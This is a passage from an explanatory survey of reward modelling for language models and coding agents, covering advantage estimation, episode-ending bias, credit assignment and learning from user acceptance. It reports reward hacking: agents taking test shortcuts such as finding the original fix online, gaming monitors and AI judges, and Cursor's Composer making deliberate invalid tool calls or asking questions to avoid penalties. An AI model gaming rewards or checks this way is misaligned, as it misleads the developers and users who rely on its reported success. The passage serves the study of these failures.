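$$A_i = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\sigma_s}.$$

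Suppose the noise variance in the example is 120 for the long answer and 1 for each of the others. The long answer's advantage then falls from 1.66 to about 0.30, as intended. But the formula still subtracts the ordinary average of 9, so the useful answer's advantage stays negative. It falls from −0.15 to about −0.26 because $\sigma_s$ is smaller than the original spread. Giving uncertain scores less weight in the average as well would address this.

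UARM should work better on near-ties. If the noise variance is larger than the variance of the scores, the estimate of the real spread is almost zero, and so are the advantages. The difference between scores of 0.49 and 0.51, which GRPO enlarges, would then have almost no effect on training.

The published experiments on UARM test only the reward model. On the half of the test scores that each method was most confident about, UARM explained 54.3%, 79.4% and 98.5% of the variance across three datasets, compared with 52.7%, 77.0% and 95.5% for the best alternatives. The abstract says that UARM reduces reward hacking, but the paper reports no policy trained with it and leaves broader tests of policy training to future work. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes a related method for image generators, GARDO, which also assumes that reward hacking occurs mostly where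 the reward model is uncertain. Like SignCert-PO, UARM and GARDO miss errors that the reward model makes with confidence.

The two claims about GRPO are compatible because one concerns extreme scores and the other concerns unreliable scores, which may be extreme or nearly tied. To find out which matters more for a reward learned from people, researchers could train PPO, RLOO and GRPO on the same reward model and compare their true rewards at equal proxy reward. *Back to Basics* comes closest to this by comparing PPO and RLOO on a shared reward model, but it predates most work on GRPO and reports only the version of each policy with the highest proxy reward.

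## Agents that act over many steps

In most of the language-model experiments so far, the policy wrote one answer and received one score. A software agent may take a hundred actions, such as reading files, running commands and editing code, before it stops. The reward then influences when the agent stops as well as what it does, and the algorithm has to work out which actions deserve credit.

### How the offset decides when an agent stops

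Suppose an agent can finish a job in 10 steps, and the environment cuts it off after 50. The reward model gives 5 for finishing, plus a constant $c$ for every step. Comparisons between clips of the same length fit any value of $c$ equally well, but the agent's best policy depends on $c$. The table shows the total reward without discounting.

| Constant per step | Finish at step 10 | Finish at step 50 | Give up after step 1 |
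|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 6 | 10 | 0.1 |
| −0.1 | 4 | 0 | −0.1 |
| −0.6 | −1 | −25 | −0.6 |

Any positive constant rewards the agent for delaying the finish as long as it can. A constant between about −0.56 and 0 produces the intended behaviour, which is to finish promptly, and a more negative one makes the agent give up at once.

Kostrikov and colleagues trace this fault to a hidden assumption that everything after an episode ends is worth zero. If the agent collected $c$ at every step until step 50 whatever it did, every policy would receive $50c$ and the constant would not affect how they compare. They replace the assumed zero with a learned reward for the state after the episode ends.

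*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two resulting tendencies survival bias and termination bias. A reward that can take either sign doesn't always avoid them. Kostrikov and colleagues note that early in training, the discriminator easily tells the agent's behaviour from the expert's, so such a reward is mostly negative and agents often learn to end the episode instead of imitating the expert.

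*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) reduced the problem to three states. The agent can move between two of them for ten steps or enter the third, which can end the episode after as few as two steps. Every step earns 1 in one version of the task and −1 in the other. In both versions, clips of equal length have equal rewards, so comparing them provides no information.

When the researchers ran an implementation of the 2017 comparison method on these tasks, the reward model kept its random initial values. If those values were around 0.05 per step, staying would earn 0.5 and leaving 0.1. At −0.05 per step, leaving would earn more than staying. Across 15 runs, some agents behaved perfectly and others did no better than random. No choice of reinforcement learning algorithm could have helped, because the reward model had learned nothing about the task.

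### Why the 2017 experiments removed early endings

Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes because the endings reveal the task. If falling ends the episode, a robot learns to stay upright from any positive reward. In the robot tasks, they replaced the endings with a penalty that the agent had to discover through the comparisons. In the Atari games, they hid lost lives and the ends of games from the agent, so it experienced one continuous episode.

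The documentation of imitation, an open-source library of reward-learning algorithms, explains that the end of an episode can reveal information about the task. An episode ends in CartPole when a pole falls, and in MountainCar when a car reaches a summit. In either task, the reward model only has to learn the sign of the reward for an agent to succeed. Removing the bias towards one sign, as Kostrikov and colleagues did, makes comparisons between algorithms fairer, but the end of the episode still reveals this information. By default, the library therefore does not run its main reward-learning algorithms on tasks with variable-length episodes.

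Developers of language-model agents can't easily adopt the same rule, because the agent has to decide when a task is finished. They can avoid the offset problem by giving each complete run one score and comparing runs on the same task. A constant added to every score then cancels, as it does for single answers. The problem returns if the reward model scores every step.

### One score for a hundred actions

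A single score for the whole run creates a different difficulty, because it makes it hard to work out how much each action contributed to the result. In their survey of reward modelling, Pan and colleagues identify such sparse rewards as the root of this problem, which is called credit assignment.

Suppose each action in a run independently raises or lowers the final score by 1 with equal probability, and the algorithm uses the run's total score as every action's advantage. A helpful action then gets a negative advantage 25% of the time in a run of 10 actions, because the other nine outweigh it, and 42% of the time in a run of 100. An action's average advantage over many runs is still correct, but the number of runs needed to see its effect grows roughly in proportion to the length of the run. Subtracting a group average doesn't help, since it changes the advantage of every action in a run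 by the same amount.

Scoring each step removes much of this noise but gives the agent more chances to exploit errors in the reward model. If the model overrates running the test suite by 0.1, an agent that runs it 50 times gains 5 extra points. With one score between 0 and 1 for the whole run, repetition could never gain more than 1. Rewarding only changes in an estimate of success would prevent this, because the rewards cancel out when the agent returns to an earlier state, but the agent could still exploit errors in the final estimate.

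Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, looked for a middle course within single answers. They argue that people judge sentences, so dividing a score among individual tokens adds detail that the human judgements never contained. Their method keeps the reward model fixed and divides its score in two stages:

1. It replaces each sentence with alternatives, measures how the reward model's score changes, and uses the results to give every sentence a share of the total.
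2. A small network divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

The shares add up to the original score, so adding a sentence does not by itself increase the total reward. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the full method's answers won 53.0% of comparisons against ordinary PPO, lost 36.5%, and tied the rest.

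The comparison with simpler versions only partly supports their argument. As they had predicted, dividing the score among tokens alone was less stable early in training at aggressive settings. But both levels of credit improved the final answers, and removing the token level hurt them more. The full method's answers beat the token-only version's by 48.6% to 41.6% and the sentence-only version's by 54.5% to 35.4%.

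The idea may carry over to agents more easily than the method. An action or a user's request is a natural unit between a token and a whole run. However, an answer stays readable when one sentence changes, whereas a different command changes what the computer returns afterwards, so measuring the effect of one action this way would require rerunning the rest of the task.

*Cursor Composer 2.5*, by the blogger pueding, describes another remedy, which the company Cursor uses for its coding agent. Runs can exceed 100,000 tokens, so the developers insert a short hint at the point where the agent should have acted differently. They then train the model without the hint to match the predictions it makes with the hint. This confines the correction to one decision, but a person or program must first identify that decision.

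### When the agent never reaches the good behaviour

Long tasks also make it harder to collect useful comparisons. In another of Freire and colleagues' tests, the agent must make ten correct two-way choices in a row, and any mistake leads to a dead end. An agent choosing at random succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average. Learning from comparisons did worse here than learning from demonstrations, because the agent has to produce a success before anyone can prefer it.

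The reward model can make this worse. It gives an unfamiliar good state an essentially random score, probably lower than that of a familiar, mediocre one. The policy then learns to avoid the good state, so that state never appears in a comparison. When the researchers made the agent act at random 10% of the time while collecting clips, results improved on this task and got no worse on the others. Collecting new data from the current policy is therefore not always enough, because a policy that has stopped exploring keeps producing the same behaviour.

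### A reward model for software agents

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model for agents that fix bugs in real software projects. The model reads the whole run and estimates the probability that the agent solved the problem. Its labels came from automatic tests, not from people, so the results show how a learned reward behaves over long runs but not how well it captures human judgement.

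Long runs were difficult for the reward model too. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, it could score only 12.5% of the runs, compared with 99.5% at 128,000. It also needed a lot of training data. Models trained on fewer than 5,000 runs sometimes chose worse solutions when they had more candidates, because they could pick a single failed run that they had mistakenly scored too high.

On runs by two versions of Qwen3-Coder, the finished model scored a successful run higher than a failed one about 77% of the time. Its predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about 5 percentage points on average (a calibration error of about 0.05).

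The researchers then trained a 30-billion-parameter agent with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that applies clipping to whole sequences instead of single tokens. They compared four rewards, and the table shows the percentage of tasks the agent solved with each one on three benchmarks.

| Reward during training | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and reward model combined | 22.4 | 35.7 | 32.5 |
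| Reward model only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 15.0 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the main benchmark used by Shum and colleagues, training with the combined reward reached 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for the tests alone. Training with the reward model alone led to faster progress at first but less later. The early gain came from the model's ability to distinguish failed attempts that were nearly correct from those that were far off. Shum and colleagues attribute the later slowdown to errors in the model's scores. This resembles the single-answer experiments in which an informative but inaccurate reward helped early and limited the final result.

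The combined reward also includes a rule, written by the developers, that penalizes the agent for leaving a run unfinished. An unfinished run scores 0.5 points lower than a finished but wrong solution with the same score from the reward model.

A reward model that helps pick the best of several runs can still fail when used for reinforcement learning. Two early reward models raised the success rate by almost the same amount when used to pick the best run, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points, but training was steady with one and collapsed with the other. The model that gave steady training had a calibration error a third as large, and its AUC, which measures how reliably it ranks successes above failures, was higher by 0.095.

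Shum and colleagues conclude that ranking and calibration both matter, but both varied at once in this comparison, so it cannot separate their effects. GSPO compares each run's score with those of other runs on the same task, so uniformly inflated scores should do little harm. Failed runs that score above successful ones are a more likely cause of the collapse, because they reverse the direction of the update.

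### Tests and AI judges can be exploited too

Automatic tests avoid the errors of a learned reward, but they have gaps that an agent can exploit. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team trained a software agent on test results and used a monitor to look for shortcuts, such as finding the original fix online. Averaged over three benchmarks, the agent passed the tests on 28.6% of tasks in flagged runs and on 40.2% in clean runs. Late in training, the pass rate could stay high while the share of clean solutions fell sharply, which resembles overoptimisation of a reward model.

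Penalising flagged behaviour during training lowered the first figure to 0.6% and raised the second to 60.5%. The monitor was part of both training and evaluation, so any shortcut it missed counted as a clean solution. The researchers reduced this risk by periodically reviewing new runs and adding the shortcuts they found to the monitor's list.

AI judges had different weaknesses. When a judge scored web pages from their code and screenshots, the agent learned to write longer and longer code. A judge that scored recordings of the page in use gave better results, and code length stayed stable. For whole software projects, the judge was another agent, which sometimes repaired bugs before grading the work. With improved instructions, it picked the best of up to four candidates 67% of the time, as measured by the projects' own tests. These judges can stand in for people at scale, but their preferences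 are not evidence of what people would have chosen.

### Learning from engineers' replies

*The Verification Horizon* also describes an experiment that starts from human reactions. Senior engineers at the company used a coding assistant in their daily work, and their replies often showed what they thought of its last attempt, with clear rejections such as "No, revert it". Another language model labelled 535,737 rounds of conversation as positive, negative or neutral, with instructions to choose "neutral" when in doubt. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the rounds were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive.

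The researchers decided against training a reward model on these labels. They argue that it would compress varied and often unstated wishes into a fixed approximation, which a stronger agent would exploit. They instead used Span-KTO, a method related to DPO that learns from approval or rejection of single attempts and doesn't need pairs. Span-KTO computes the same implicit reward as DPO, apart from the factor $\beta$, over everything the assistant did in response to one request. Training raises this reward above a running average for approved work and pushes it below that average for rejected work. It treats neutral rounds as ordinary examples to imitate. A long conversation therefore provides several judgements, each covering one request, which is a compromise between scoring every token and scoring the whole run.

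A model trained with Span-KTO solved 59.8% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for one trained by plain imitation of the same conversations. On an internal benchmark, Span-KTO raised the success rate from 14.8% to 28.1%. Ignoring rejected work lowered the average success rate over three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, presumably because a failed attempt still contains many sensible actions.

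This is good evidence that ordinary replies contain a useful training signal. It does not test the argument against reward models, because the comparison was with forms of imitation, not with reinforcement learning using a reward model trained on the same labels. The labels also depend on another model's interpretation of what the engineers meant.

### Products that learn from acceptance and rejection

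Some products use people's actions directly as the reward. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a system in Cursor's code editor that suggests the programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. A policy gradient trains the model on these choices, with no reward model.

The system also has to decide when to suggest nothing, so the zero point of the reward matters. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability $p$, a suggestion earns on average

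$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model should make suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Adding 0.1 to the rewards for accepted and rejected suggestions would lower the threshold to 15%. A reward model trained only on comparisons between suggestions could not supply this threshold, because the added constant would leave every comparison unchanged.

The developers wanted data from the current policy, as policy gradients require. Releasing a new version and collecting enough responses for the next update took them 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore rose by only about 1%, while the number of unwanted ones fell.

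Recorded rejections can be hard to interpret. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* demonstrates a similar open system, which counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes another edit or does not press Tab within 10 seconds. A user who takes 11 seconds to accept a suggestion would be recorded as having rejected it.

Other developers do train models to predict what users will do. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat system with separate models that predict signals such as whether a user will continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. Its developers used these two predictions to select training examples, but they call using such signals in reinforcement learning an open question. Their caution seems reasonable, since an answer can keep someone talking without helping them.

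### Two exploits in a production agent

Cursor has extended the approach from single suggestions to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version about every five hours. They keep the data almost entirely on-policy because older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. They do not name the learning algorithm or say whether a trained model converts the responses into rewards.

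In a test with users, edits by the updated agent remained in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These measures are similar to the responses that supplied the reward, so they may miss the same problems the reward missed, as happened in the trials of the sycophantic ChatGPT update.

Composer also exploited the reward in two ways. The developers at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, meaning a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, since these examples never earned a negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

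Both exploits resemble the agent that gives up after one step. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure −1, and the agent has a 20% chance of success. Trying earns −0.6 on average, so any action that earns zero is better. After each failed attempt, training also lowers the probability of trying, which makes the broken call more likely even if the algorithm never updates on that call.

The developers fixed the first exploit by counting broken calls as failures. They noticed the second because the agent was editing less and less, and they then changed the reward. Real users expose some exploits by complaining when an agent stops doing its job, but they would not complain about an exploit they like.

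Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours between messages from their users. Each judgement would then be clearer, because the user would see a finished result instead of a single edit. But each judgement would also cover many more actions, which would make credit assignment harder.
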